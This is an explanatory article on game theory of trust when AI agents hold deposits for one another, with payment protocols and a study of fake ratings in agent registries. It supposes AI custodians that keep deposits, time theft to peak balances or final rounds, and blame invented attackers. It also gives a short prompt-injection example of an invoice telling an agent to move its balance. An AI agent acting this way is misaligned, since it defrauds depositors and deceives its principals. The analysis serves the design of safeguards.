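# Delayed exchange and custody between autonomous AI agents

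## What is a delayed exchange, and why is it risky between AI agents?

In a delayed exchange, one side performs first and must wait for the other to perform. Examples include paying a builder before the work starts and leaving a suitcase at a hotel desk. During the wait, a custodian holds value that belongs, or is owed, to the depositor, who is the party waiting. A custodian defects when it keeps, spends or withholds what it agreed to return or deliver.

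AI agents now enter exchanges of this kind. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes such an agent as a language model that runs in a loop of planning a step, acting through software tools and observing the outcome. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal.

### A deposit of 100 dollars

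Agent A leaves 100 dollars with agent B for a month. The safekeeping is worth 5 dollars to A, and B charges a 2 dollar fee. The deal can end in three ways.

| What happens | Result for A | Result for B |
|---|---|---|
| A makes no deposit | 0 | 0 |
| A deposits and B returns the money | +3 | +2 |
| A deposits and B keeps the money | −100 | +100 |

Suppose that A and B deal only once, that nobody enforces their agreement, and that each cares only about its own result. Game theorists solve such a game by starting from the last move. At the end of the month, B can return the deposit and earn 2 dollars or keep it and gain 100, so it keeps the money. A can predict that it would lose 100 dollars, so it makes no deposit. Both gain nothing, although a completed deposit would have earned them 5 dollars in total. This result is called the subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that each move is the best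 one available given what will follow it. A promise from B does not help, because it doesn't change the numbers in the table. The prospect of further deposits might help, since B would lose later fees if it kept the money.

In practice A will rarely be certain what B will do. Let *p* be the probability, in A's estimate, that B returns the money. A's expected gain from depositing is

3*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 103*p* − 100,

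which is zero or more only if *p* is at least 100/103, or about 97 per cent. One defection wipes out the gains from 33 good months. For any deal in which the depositor stands to gain *G* and to lose *L*, the same reasoning gives a minimum of *L*/(*L* + *G*). The formula treats every dollar alike, so a depositor that could not afford to lose the 100 would want better odds still.

### How people behave in the same position

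*Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995) turned this problem into an experiment that economists now call the trust game. Two strangers each receive 10 dollars. The sender may pass any part of this to the receiver, and the experimenters triple that amount. The receiver then decides how much to give back. The players play once and stay anonymous, which rules out reputation, contracts and punishment. If both care only about money, the receiver returns nothing and the sender, expecting this, sends nothing.

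However, 30 of the 32 senders passed some money on, and the average amount sent was $5.16, according to EconPort's handbook page on the experiment, *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*. Among the 28 receivers whose partner had sent more than a dollar, about four in ten gave back more than the partner had sent, while twelve gave back a dollar or nothing. On average, senders lost 50 cents. The researchers then ran the game with a second group, who first read a summary of how the first group had played. Senders in this group gained $1.10 on average, but six of 24 receivers still returned a dollar or nothing.

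Later work supports both parts of the result. Johnson and Mislin, in *Cultures of Kindness*, pooled 84 runs of the game from 29 countries, with 11,913 players, and found people consistently more trusting and more trustworthy than the theory predicts. Average transfers ranged from 31 per cent of the sender's money in one study to 76 per cent in another, and differences in experimental procedure explained about 40 per cent of the variation in trust. Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, point out that senders also lost money on average in many of the later studies.

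This level of honesty would be far too low for A, which can tolerate a failure rate of only about 3 per cent. In the original experiment, between a quarter and two-fifths of the receivers returned next to nothing. The comparison is loose, because those receivers were sharing out a windfall, while B would be handing back somebody else's savings. The experiment also tested people, and separate experiments are needed to show how language models play the game.

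### Three forms of delayed exchange

The running example is a case of safekeeping. Agents also trade by paying before the work is done or by working before they are paid, and a different party is the custodian in each case.

| Form | What the custodian holds | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Payment before work | The seller holds the buyer's money | From payment until delivery |
| Work before payment | The buyer holds the finished work and the price it still owes | From delivery until payment |
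| Safekeeping | The custodian holds the owner's asset | From the deposit until an agreed date, or until the owner asks for it back |

The forms of delayed exchange differ in how much trust they need. A buyer that pays 100 dollars in advance for a data set worth 130 dollars to it stands to gain 30 dollars or lose 100, so it should pay if it thinks the chance of delivery is at least 100/130, or about 77 per cent. A seller that spends 60 dollars on computing for a job priced at 100 dollars risks 60 to gain 40, so it needs at least a 60 per cent chance of payment. Safekeeping needs more trust because the owner's benefit is usually small compared with the sum at risk.

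They also differ in how easily the parties can tell whether the custodian has performed. It is clear whether the 100 dollars have come back, but a buyer and seller may honestly disagree about whether a report or a piece of code meets the order. A buyer of digital work can also refuse to pay, offer to send the file back, and still keep a copy.

The length of the wait matters in all three forms. An agent that pays for a single database query may be exposed for a second or two, but if the wait is a month, B's circumstances have time to change.

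### What changes when the parties are AI agents

A human custodian who steals 100 dollars risks a lawsuit and a bad reputation, which make the theft less worthwhile. Xu (2026) argues in *The Agent Economy* that these risks don't deter software agents. A victim can't sue an agent, because it has no legal personhood. Prison or a fine would do little to deter it, shame would do nothing, and the worst consequence it faces for a breach is being shut down. The argument is strongest for the independent agents Xu envisages, which would own assets and trade without a human sponsor. Most current agents act for a person or company with a bank account, and whether a victim could find that person or company and make them pay is a question of legal liability.

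The principal also complicates the incentives. If B keeps the 100 dollars, the money will normally go to B's principal, and the model that made the decision owns nothing. A therefore has to assess both the model and its principal. An honest model offers little protection if its principal can take the keys to the wallet or order the model to keep the deposit, and a model may make mistakes even if its principal is honest.

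A also can't easily be sure who B is. Xu explains that an agent on a blockchain can create its own identity by generating a pair of cryptographic keys, without anyone's permission. An agent that defects under one name can return under another. B's principal can also copy B, so that several running programs control the same deposit. The principal can replace B's model halfway through the month, so that a model A never assessed is responsible for returning the money. If the principal shuts B down and loses the keys, nobody gets the 100 dollars.

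B may also fail even if its principal is honest. A language model receives both its instructions and its working material as text, which leaves it open to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in what the agent reads so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions. For example, an invoice sent to B might contain a line telling it to transfer its balance to a new address. B may also be unreliable without any attack. As a custodian, it must remember an obligation for a month, and Reid and colleagues note that language models tend to lose track of a task over long stretches of text.

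Even when each of these risks is small, together they can make a deposit unprofitable for A. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that B or its principal is dishonest, a 1 per cent chance that an update or shutdown prevents the return, and a 1 per cent chance that an attacker hijacks B. If the three are independent, the probability that A gets its money back is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or 97.03 per cent. This is below the minimum of 97.09 per cent that A needs to break even, so A would lose about 6 cents on the average deposit.

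Speed makes the damage harder to contain. Xu expects a single agent to carry out millions of tasks a day, many for a fraction of a cent, and at those prices human supervision costs far more than the transaction is worth. A seller that takes a tenth of a cent for an answer and never sends it costs each customer almost nothing. By doing this a million times, it can collect 1,000 dollars, perhaps before anyone has reason to check.

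How much anyone can do about a defection depends on who runs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations. If one company operates both A and B, it can order the money back. If two companies have joined a marketplace with common rules, neither controls the other's agent, but the rules may provide a remedy. The risks described here are greatest on the open internet, where there is no central authority and failures can arise that no single organisation's controls can reach.

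Software agents have some advantages over human traders. An agent can log every message and transfer, which leaves a fuller record than most human deals do. A depositor can inspect the code around a model if the operator publishes it, though the model itself is much harder to read. Special hardware can provide evidence that a remote machine is running the program its operator claims. Most importantly, ordinary code can restrict what an agent is able to do. The software that turns a model's output into actions can hold a large transfer until a person approves it, or allow payments only to A's address. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the specification for AP2, a protocol Google introduced for purchases by agents, treats any agent built on a language model as a potential attacker and requires deterministic code, which follows fixed rules, to carry out every check on a payment.

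### Agent payments in late 2026

Agents already spend real money. Roberts (2026), in *AI agents are shopping like never before*, reported in October that Mastercard's head of product saw a "turning point", which he attributed to personal agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots. One of the main payment systems, x402, is an open standard that lets a web server answer a request with a price and an agent reply with a signed payment. Coinbase contributed it, and the Linux Foundation (2026) announced in July that a new body with 40 members had begun to oversee it. Two of the three methods in x402's *Payment Schemes* only move money: the buyer authorises either a fixed price or a maximum, within which the seller charges for actual use. The intermediary that checks the payment and submits it to the blockchain holds no funds, as Cloudflare explains. AP2 does not provide for holding money either,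 but supplies signed mandates, which prove what an agent had authority to buy, and receipts that can serve as evidence in a dispute. Google no longer runs AP2 alone; *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* announced its transfer to that industry standards association. Mastercard (2026) launched Agent Pay for Machines in June. A business sets a spending limit, which is recorded in a smart contract (a program on a blockchain that moves assets only by its own rules). The agent pays with vouchers, which sellers submit later for a settlement that Mastercard guarantees. Mastercard's description mentions no locked deposit, so this system too appears only to move money, with a guarantee that protects sellers who deliver first.

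The third x402 method, *Batch Settlement*, does hold money. The buyer first deposits funds in a smart contract on a blockchain, which holds them in escrow. With each request, the buyer signs a voucher for the total it owes so far, and the seller answers without waiting for a transfer. From time to time the seller submits its latest vouchers to collect the money, and any unspent balance can go back to the buyer. The default deposit is five times the maximum price of one request, so an agent buying weather reports at one cent each would deposit five cents. The seller works before it is paid, but the buyer has already deposited the money. The seller still bears some risk because the buyer can start to withdraw its deposit. The withdrawal takes effect after a delay, which is one day in x402's sample code, and a seller that has not submitted its vouchers by then can lose what it has earned.

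## When does it pay a custodian to return what it holds?

In a single deal, B does best by keeping the 100 dollars. Now suppose A brings a new deposit every month, but leaves for good if B ever keeps one. A theft then costs B all the fees it would have earned later.

Write *V* for the deposit and *f* for the fee. At the end of the month B can keep *V* and earn nothing more from A, or it can return the money, collect *f* and expect more fees in later months. The continuation factor δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, is the weight B gives to the next round of dealing. B counts next month's fee as δ*f*, the one after as δ²*f*, and so on. Returning the deposit is therefore worth

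*f* + δ*f* + δ²*f* + … = *f*/(1 − δ),

and it pays B to be honest if

*f*/(1 − δ) ≥ *V*.

With a fee of 2 dollars and a deposit of 100, δ must be at least 0.98. At δ = 0.95, the fees are worth 2/0.05 = 40 dollars, so A can trust B with at most 40 dollars.

*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) gives a similar condition for firms whose promises no court enforces. Such a firm keeps its word only if the present value of the profits it expects from future sales exceeds what it would gain by cheating once.

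The continuation factor, δ, combines impatience with the chance that there is no next round. If B values a payment one month away at 99.5 per cent of its face value, and the dealing has a 98.5 per cent chance of continuing each month, δ is 0.995 × 0.985, or about 0.98. If B is perfectly patient, a δ of 0.98 means that the dealing lasts 50 months on average. That is more than four years, a long time for a software agent to stay in service. Over those 50 months, monthly fees of 2 dollars add up to 100 dollars.

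More frequent trade raises the amount that some custodians can safely be trusted with. Take a seller that receives payment in advance and makes 2 dollars of profit on each order. At a monthly δ of 0.95, a buyer that orders once a month can safely prepay 40 dollars. If the buyer orders four times a month, δ from one order to the next is about 0.987 and the limit rises to 157 dollars. Shorter rounds don't raise the limit for safekeeping, because the fee depends on how long the custodian holds the asset. If B earned 50 cents a week instead of 2 dollars a month, the limit would be 39 dollars.

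The condition also depends on A's threat to leave for good after a theft. If A came back after a year, the theft would cost B only the current fee and the next 12, which are worth about 23 dollars at δ = 0.98. A might well want to come back if B were the only custodian, since the service is worth 3 dollars a month to A after the fee. The threat is easier to believe when A can use another custodian.

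### Thefts that A does not notice

A will always notice that 100 dollars are missing, but may not know why. B could keep the money and claim that an attacker stole it. Let *q* be the probability that A realises that B took it. With probability 1 − *q*, A believes the excuse and carries on as before.

If B returns the deposit, it gets *f* now and future fees worth δ*f*/(1 − δ). If it keeps the deposit, it gets *V* now and still has a 1 − *q* chance of those future fees. Honesty pays if

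*f* + *q*δ*f*/(1 − δ) ≥ *V*.

At δ = 0.98 and *q* = 0.5, the left side is 2 + 0.5 × 98 = 51, so the largest safe deposit falls from 100 dollars to 51. The table gives the largest safe deposit, in dollars, for other values of δ and *q*.

| δ | A recognises every theft | A recognises half | A recognises one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 21 | 5.80 |
| 0.98 | 100 | 51 | 11.80 |
| 0.99 | 200 | 101 | 21.80 |

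*Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980) showed that poor detection has the same effect on a seller as a higher interest rate. If customers miss half of all cuts in quality, the effective rate doubles. The fee B needs also nearly doubles. If A recognises only half of B's thefts and δ = 0.98, B must earn 3.92 dollars a month for A to safely leave 100 dollars with it.

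Late detection has a similar effect. Suppose A leaves its 100 dollars with B and tries to withdraw them only once a year. B can spend the money at the start of the year, report the full balance and keep collecting fees until A asks for the money back. At δ = 0.98, a 12-month delay lowers the safe deposit from 100 dollars to about 78. A can shorten the delay by having B hold the money at a blockchain address that anyone can watch. A will then see any transfer at once, but may not know whether B or an attacker made it.

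### Known last rounds

Suppose both agents know that their twelfth deposit will be the last. In the twelfth month B has no future fees to lose, so it keeps the money. A foresees this and makes no twelfth deposit. The eleventh deposit is now the last one, and B has no reason to return that either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier deposit, so A never makes the first. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) contains a short proof of this result for a game in which language-model agents decide whether to give up some of their own payoff to help one another.

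The argument fails if nobody knows which round is the last. According to *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), self-interested players defect throughout if they know the final round, but if they don't, they can rationally cooperate when they think the game is likely enough to continue. Not all models follow this theory. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested models in ten-round games with an announced end. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in most games until round nine and never in round ten, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round.

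The last round between AI agents often has a date known in advance. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. OpenAI publishes a list of shutdown dates. On June 2, 2026, for example, it announced that it would shut down one of its image models on December 1. If B runs on a model with a published retirement date, A and B can both count the months left.

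If B's operator replaces a retiring model with a newer one and keeps A as a customer, the fees continue and the operator still has a reason to be honest. B is in its last round if the operator plans to close the service, or if the old model gives no weight to anything after its own retirement. The operator may know about a closure before A does.

Suppose B returns every deposit until it learns that the current month is its last, and then keeps what it holds. Since A needs about a 97 per cent chance of getting its money back, the chance that any given month is the last can be no more than about 2.9 per cent, so B's service must last at least 34 months on average. Klein and Leffler likewise allow for some customers buying from a firm in its final period and losing their money. Buying can still be worthwhile on average if nobody knows in advance when that period will come.

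### Custodians at their peak holdings

B can also choose when to steal. Suppose its fee is always 2 per cent of the deposit and its δ is 0.98. It now holds 100 dollars, and A has announced that the next deposit and all later ones will be only 60. If B returns the 100 and every later deposit, it earns 2 dollars now and fees of 1.20 a month from then on, which are worth 58.80 today, for a total of 60.80. Returning the 100 and keeping the next deposit is also worth 60.80, so B does better to keep the 100.

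If A had instead announced that deposits would rise to 150 dollars, returning the 100 would be worth 149 to B, so even a custodian that meant to steal would wait. A custodian is therefore most tempted to steal when its holdings have peaked and are about to fall, and good behaviour while the balance is growing is weak evidence of what it will do then.

A should compare B's future fees with the most B could take at one time, because even if the average balance is safe, the balance can sometimes rise high enough that B would gain more by keeping it. An agent that collects payments for a shop might usually hold 40 dollars, but hold 400 for a few days before a holiday. If it serves many shops with the same busy season, their balances all peak at the same time.

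### The folk theorem

Honest dealing is possible when δ is high enough, but it is not the only possible outcome. The main result about repeated games is the folk theorem. In the version relevant here, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any division of the gains from dealing, provided each gets more than it could secure by itself. A and B can each secure 0 by refusing to deal, so at δ = 0.98 they could settle on honest custody for a fee of 2, 3 or 4 dollars.

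A and B could also settle into a pattern with no deposits. If A expects B to keep every deposit, A makes none. If B expects A never to come back whatever B does, B would keep any deposit it received. Neither can gain by changing its behaviour alone, however patient both are.

B could also steal only occasionally. Suppose it returns 39 deposits, keeps the fortieth and then starts again, and A knows this. A gains 117 dollars in the 39 honest months, which more than covers the 100 it loses in the fortieth. If both are very patient and the alternative is never to deal again, A does better to tolerate the theft.

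A therefore can't use the theorem to predict which outcome to expect from a particular custodian. The outcome depends on what each agent believes about the other when they start, and two agents that could both gain from honest dealing may never get as far as a first deposit. A can try to change those beliefs through the fee it pays and the size of its first deposit.

### Paying the custodian more than its costs

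So far the whole fee has counted as profit. Suppose B spends 1 dollar a month on computing and security. When B decides whether to return a deposit, it has already spent that month's dollar, so returning the deposit earns it 2 dollars now but only 1 dollar in each later month. At δ = 0.98 the largest safe deposit falls to 2 + 49 = 51 dollars. If competition pushed the fee down to B's costs, future business would be worth nothing to B, and it would have no reason to return anything larger than the current fee.

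Klein and Leffler reached this conclusion for ordinary firms. When customers can't judge quality before they buy, a firm that charges the normal competitive price for good quality will always gain by cheating. Their remedy is for customers to pay a higher price. They call the extra "protection money" and trace the idea to Adam Smith, who thought goldsmiths earned high wages because people trusted them with precious metals.

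If B's monthly cost is *c*, the fee that keeps it honest is

*f* ≥ *c* + (1 − δ)(*V* − *c*).

With costs of 1 dollar, a deposit of 100 dollars and δ = 0.98, the fee must be at least 2.98 dollars. Of this, 1.98 dollars is a premium for honesty, which adds up to almost 24 dollars a year for every 100 dollars in B's care. Shapiro's formula for sellers has the same form, with the premium equal to the interest rate multiplied by what the seller would save by cheating.

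A premium can't make every deal work. A values the safekeeping at 5 dollars a month and won't pay more than that. If B's costs are 1 dollar a month, no fee A would accept will keep B from stealing 100 dollars when δ is below about 0.96. Even where a suitable fee exists, A must know B's costs and its δ to calculate it, and a high fee may reflect inefficiency rather than a premium. Klein and Leffler suggest that customers can look for spending that would be wasted if the firm lost their trade, such as an elaborate shop sign. A bond that B would forfeit if it stole serves the same purpose more directly.

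High fees should also attract competitors, but customers who understand the problem will refuse a cheaper custodian, because a custodian earning low fees has too little to lose by cheating. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, adds that the premium repays sellers for building a reputation. In his 1980 version of the model, a newcomer must at first sell good products at the price of poor ones and take a loss. If newcomers could charge the full price at once, dishonest sellers would enter, cheat their first customers and leave. Klein and Leffler assume that a firm caught cheating can't return under a new name, which is much less safe to assume of software agents.

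### Starting with small deposits

A will rarely know B's δ, but it can begin with a sum it can afford to lose. Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, modelled two partners who are unsure of each other's motives. They set the stakes together, and each then decides whether to cooperate or betray the other. In one equilibrium, they start with low stakes and learn about each other as the relationship develops. In a related model, *Starting Small and Commitment*, two partners who both want to cooperate can do so however pessimistic they are at first. Cooperation can also begin with small stakes in the communities Ghosh and Ray (1996) studied, where people know little about one another's past.

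The method works by giving a bad partner a reason to cheat early, so the deposits must not grow too fast. Suppose B has a δ of only 0.5 and charges 2 per cent, and A's first deposit is 10 dollars. If the next deposit will be 100 dollars, waiting is worth 0.20 + 0.5 × 100 = 50.20 dollars to B, so B returns the 10 and steals the 100. If the next deposit will be 19 dollars, waiting is worth only 9.70 dollars, so B steals the 10 at once, and A loses only that amount in learning that B steals.

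In general, B will steal now instead of waiting for the next deposit if that deposit is smaller than (*V* − *f*)/δ. To expose a custodian with a δ of 0.9, A must raise its deposits by less than 9 per cent a month, so going from 10 dollars to 100 takes more than two years. Custodians that are almost patient enough to be honest are the hardest to expose, because A must raise its deposits even more slowly. At δ = 0.97 the limit is about 1 per cent a month.

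People seem to learn with practice to start small and raise the stakes later. Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2018), in *Building rational cooperation on their own*, had pairs of strangers play two rounds of a game in which each could keep some tokens or give the partner three times as many. The players could choose how to divide a fixed total stake between the rounds. Joint earnings were highest with about 60 per cent of the stake in the second round, and players moved towards that division over repeated games with new partners. Putting still more into the second round made it too tempting to keep the tokens in that round. The players also earned more when they chose to start small than when a computer imposed the same stakes.

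If B is an AI agent and returns a small test deposit, this is evidence only about the model B was running at the time. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent with OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent with the later GPT-5 Nano, so A should go back to small deposits if B changes its model. Small first deposits also protect less against an operator that runs thousands of agents under different names and steals a little through each.

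### Does a language model have a continuation factor?

All these calculations assume that B weighs future fees against present gains. A sceptic could object that a language model doesn't do this, and so has no δ of its own. It doesn't own the fees, can't spend the stolen money, and won't remember last month's deposit unless its software supplies a record.

Researchers have tried to measure discount rates in models by asking them to choose between a small reward soon and a larger one later. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports rates three to eight times lower than those of people. By the standard formula for the study's questionnaire, such rates reduce the value of a payment one month away by roughly 5 to 12 per cent. B can tolerate a reduction of only 2 per cent, so even these models would be too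 impatient in B's place. The comparison is rough because, under the formula, the discount rate falls as the delay grows.

The models' patience also varied with the context. Step-by-step reasoning made a model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) less patient and one with 8 billion more patient. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models' willingness to wait did not change with the size and delay of the reward in the way standard theories of discounting predict.

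Larger models can at least follow a deadline. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered 30 models a choice between 20,000 dollars in six months and a larger sum in ten years. When the money had to arrive within one to five years, the small model they mainly studied chose the ten-year option about half the time. Only leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI chose correctly in at least 95 per cent of cases. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) found that models in repeated games referred to the stated chance of the game ending when explaining their moves, and that Google's Gemini adapted to it better than OpenAI's models did. These tests used imaginary money and points, so they are weak evidence of how B would treat a real deposit.

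The main reply to the objection is that B's operator has a δ even if the model does not. The operator receives the money, chooses the model and writes its instructions. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that prompts stressing the future led two reasoning models to choose later rewards. An operator with access to a model's internal activity can also alter that activity directly. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a fixed pattern to it and raised the odds that a model would prefer a long-term answer to a short-term one by a factor of about 3.4. An operator that runs into financial trouble can use the same methods to make B less patient. A can therefore start with ordinary questions about the operator, such as how long it has been in business and whether it is short of cash.

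Training may also give an agent a δ. Developers often use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results and usually discounts later rewards by a factor that plays the same role as δ. A model trained to earn profits from long trading relationships might protect its future fees without being told to.

Training could also produce a model that returns deposits without calculating whether it would gain more by keeping them. Klein and Leffler assume that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake, but a model trained to keep its word might return the money even in a last round. Claude Opus 4.6 may be an example, as it cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the final round of Affonso's games. However, Affonso cautions that the model may simply not have applied backward induction, and the rate is far below the 97 per cent that A needs.

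## Does reputation work when an agent can change its name or its model?

If A needs a custodian only once, B loses nothing when A leaves for good. B may still return the 100 dollars if other depositors would hear of a theft and stay away. If B stole the money, it would lose the same fees as before, but from different customers, so the same limits apply. At δ = 0.98, the largest safe deposit is 100 dollars, or 51 if only half of the later customers hear of the theft and act on it.

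Having more customers does not make mass theft less attractive. If 20 agents have each left 100 dollars with B at the same time, B risks 20 streams of fees but can take 2,000 dollars, so the limit for each customer stays at 100 dollars.

### How strangers punish a thief

The economic historian Avner Greif studied the letters of the Maghribi traders, eleventh-century Jewish merchants from North Africa who sent goods to agents in distant Mediterranean ports. In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989), he argues that the merchants spread news of cheating by letter and that none of them would hire an agent who had cheated another member. Even merchants he had not cheated had a selfish reason to refuse him, because an agent who has lost most of his future business has little reason to stay honest unless he is paid more. Edwards and Ogilvie (2012) reject this history in *Contract Enforcement,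 Institutions, and Social Capital*, arguing that the traders relied on courts and that none of Greif's cases shows merchants acting as a coalition.

*The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models a private judge, the law merchant, at the medieval Champagne fairs. Before a deal, a trader pays the judge to check whether the partner has an unpaid judgment. If the partner then cheats, the judge can award damages but can't force payment. The judge lists any cheat who refuses to pay, and later traders who check the list won't cooperate with him. Only a trader who checked beforehand may bring a case, which gives traders a reason to pay for the check. The scheme also depends on the judge, who could demand bribes from honest traders by threatening to list them.

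Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, studied how little information traders need to sustain cooperation. In one version of his model, traders know only what has happened to them. A victim of one defection defects on every later partner, and distrust spreads until nobody cooperates. Fear of this collapse can keep a small group of patient traders honest, but a single mistake can trigger it. In another version, each trader carries a public label that shows recent misconduct, and punishing a guilty trader does not count as misconduct. With these labels, cooperation can survive even in large groups.

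Reputation protects A only if B keeps a name that others recognise, reports about B are true, and depositors that B never harmed are willing to refuse it. The last condition should be easy for software agents to meet, since they can check a record before every deal with almost no effort. The other two are harder, because B can take a new name after a theft and can invent customers to praise it. These invented customers are called Sybil identities, which are many identities that one party secretly controls.

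### The price of a new name

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies a large population of traders who meet at random and can change their names for free. If newcomers received full trust, a cheat could always return under a new name and be trusted again. Cooperation can survive if newcomers accept bad treatment at first. Friedman and Resnick prove that, when traders occasionally make mistakes, no other equilibrium sustains much more cooperation. An entry fee lets people trust newcomers at once, but it keeps out traders who expect to earn little.

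Suppose B can keep a deposit *V*, pay an entry cost *E* and start again under a new name that depositors trust as much as the old one. Theft brings in *V* − *E* and honesty brings in the fee *f*. Later fees are the same either way, so honesty pays if

*E* ≥ *V* − *f*.

A can safely leave a deposit of 100 dollars only if the entry cost is at least 98 dollars. If the entry cost is 10 dollars, A can safely leave at most 12 dollars.

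Honest newcomers also have to pay the entry cost. At δ = 0.98, a newcomer's expected fees are worth 98 dollars on the day it enters, so it just breaks even. At δ = 0.95, they are worth 38 dollars, and an entry cost of 38 dollars protects a deposit of only 40. The same limits of 100 and 40 dollars apply when B can't change its name, so an entry cost can replace a permanent name but can't make larger deposits safe.

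Depositors could make newcomers wait instead of charging them. A custodian with a δ of 0.99 would have to wait 68 months before the lost fees were worth 98 dollars.

Friedman and Resnick also suggest free names that nobody can replace. An intermediary would issue each person one name per marketplace, using encryption so that it could not tell which name belonged to whom. Since an operator can copy software, such a name would have to belong to the agent's principal. Several current projects aim to link agents to their principals. In *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent*, McConvey (2026) describes a proposal for verified organisational identity in agent payments from GLEIF, the foundation behind a global system of company identifiers. In *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity*, Constantin (2026) reports that Cerf, one of the internet's designers, has joined a project to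 show who is behind an agent. Linking agents to their principals reduces privacy. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) writes that identifying agents was a recurring problem at a recent internet standards meeting, and asks what it would mean for the people they act for.

### Good reputations and larger deposits

Even if B keeps the same name and reports about it are true, a good reputation changes how much B can steal. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this effect.

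An agent in the model has a score and a measure of how much evidence supports it. Customers entrust more money to the agent when either rises, and they entrust nothing if either is zero. In each period the agent can serve them honestly for a fixed percentage fee, or steal a share θ (theta) of the money it holds. Honest work takes effort, and that effort improves the score. After a theft the agent either starts again under a new name, with a low score and a thin record, or keeps the old name with a lower score. It may also have to pay a fixed cost to resume business. The agent chooses whatever gives it the most money over time, with later income discounted by a factor δ.

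A better reputation has two opposite effects. It raises the future fees that the agent would lose by stealing, and it raises the amount available to steal. When reputation changes very slowly and the agent has posted no collateral, the temptation to steal grows with reputation if

θ > *r*/(1 − δ),

where *r* is the fee per dollar held. B can take everything, so θ is 1, and its fee is 2 per cent. The temptation therefore grows whenever δ is below 0.98. At δ = 0.95, each extra dollar that B's reputation attracts adds a dollar to what it can steal but only 40 cents to the value of its fees. At δ = 0.99 it adds 2 dollars to the value of the fees, and a better reputation makes B safer.

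B can stay honest for a while as the temptation to steal grows. Suppose that B's δ is 0.95, returning under a new name costs 30 dollars, and a new name attracts deposits of 10 dollars. By the model's formula, B stays honest while its deposits are below about 44 dollars and steals once they are higher. Its good record with deposits of 20 or 30 dollars would be genuine, and would attract the larger deposits that make theft worthwhile.

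Gatta and colleagues also solved the model by computer for reputations that change faster. The simple rule became less accurate, and in some cases the temptation rose over part of the range and fell over the rest. Theft was generally worthwhile in fewer situations when the thief had to start again than when it could keep its old name with a lower score. Slow-moving averages therefore punish theft only weakly. If each new rating counts for 1 per cent of the score, a rating of zero after a theft lowers a perfect score of 100 only to 99.

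In the model, customers increase their deposits by a fixed rule. A depositor that knew B's δ would instead stop at the safe limit, however good B's ratings were. The model also leaves out false ratings and luck, and it keeps θ and the fee constant. The result applies most directly to marketplaces that raise an agent's limits automatically as its ratings improve.

### Ratings in a public registry

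ERC-8004 is a standard for blockchain registries where agents publish an identity and customers rate them. The registries opened on Ethereum on January 29, 2026, and on BNB Smart Chain and Base a few days later. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on the three chains up to May 13. They downloaded the files in which agents describe their services, calculated what each rating had cost to submit, and checked whether reviewers had ever paid for anything. To find Sybil reviewers (multiple accounts controlled by one party), they grouped reviewers whose first funds came from the same account.

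| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of all ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no other ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

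Most registrations are placeholders. The agents in the second row come closest to working, but listing a service does not prove that it runs. The registries have grown a lot since May. ASPERN, a company that tracks automated finance, has counted 941,317 registrations, and 22 per cent of them have a readable description.

The Sybil figures are less certain, because a shared source of money does not prove shared control. Unrelated people who withdrew their first coins from the same exchange could look connected. But some groups' behavior is hard to explain innocently. On BNB Smart Chain, one account had funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of all ratings on that chain, for only 312 agents. Where an agent also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised its score by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by a median of 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

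On each chain, at least 98.7 per cent of ratings had neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task, so very few came with evidence that a deal had taken place. Only 6.2 per cent of reviewers on Base had ever made the type of payment that x402 uses. Of the 669 ratings on Base that cited such a payment, 668 led to the escrow contract of a single marketplace.

The standard's summary function takes an unweighted average and accepts almost any number, so one rating can move a score to almost any value. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero. Even if ratings could not exceed 100, one more perfect rating would lift the typical agent on each chain above 90. At the median price on Base, B could give a new name 100 perfect ratings for 27 cents, plus the registration fee. Protecting A's deposit required an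 entry cost of $98.

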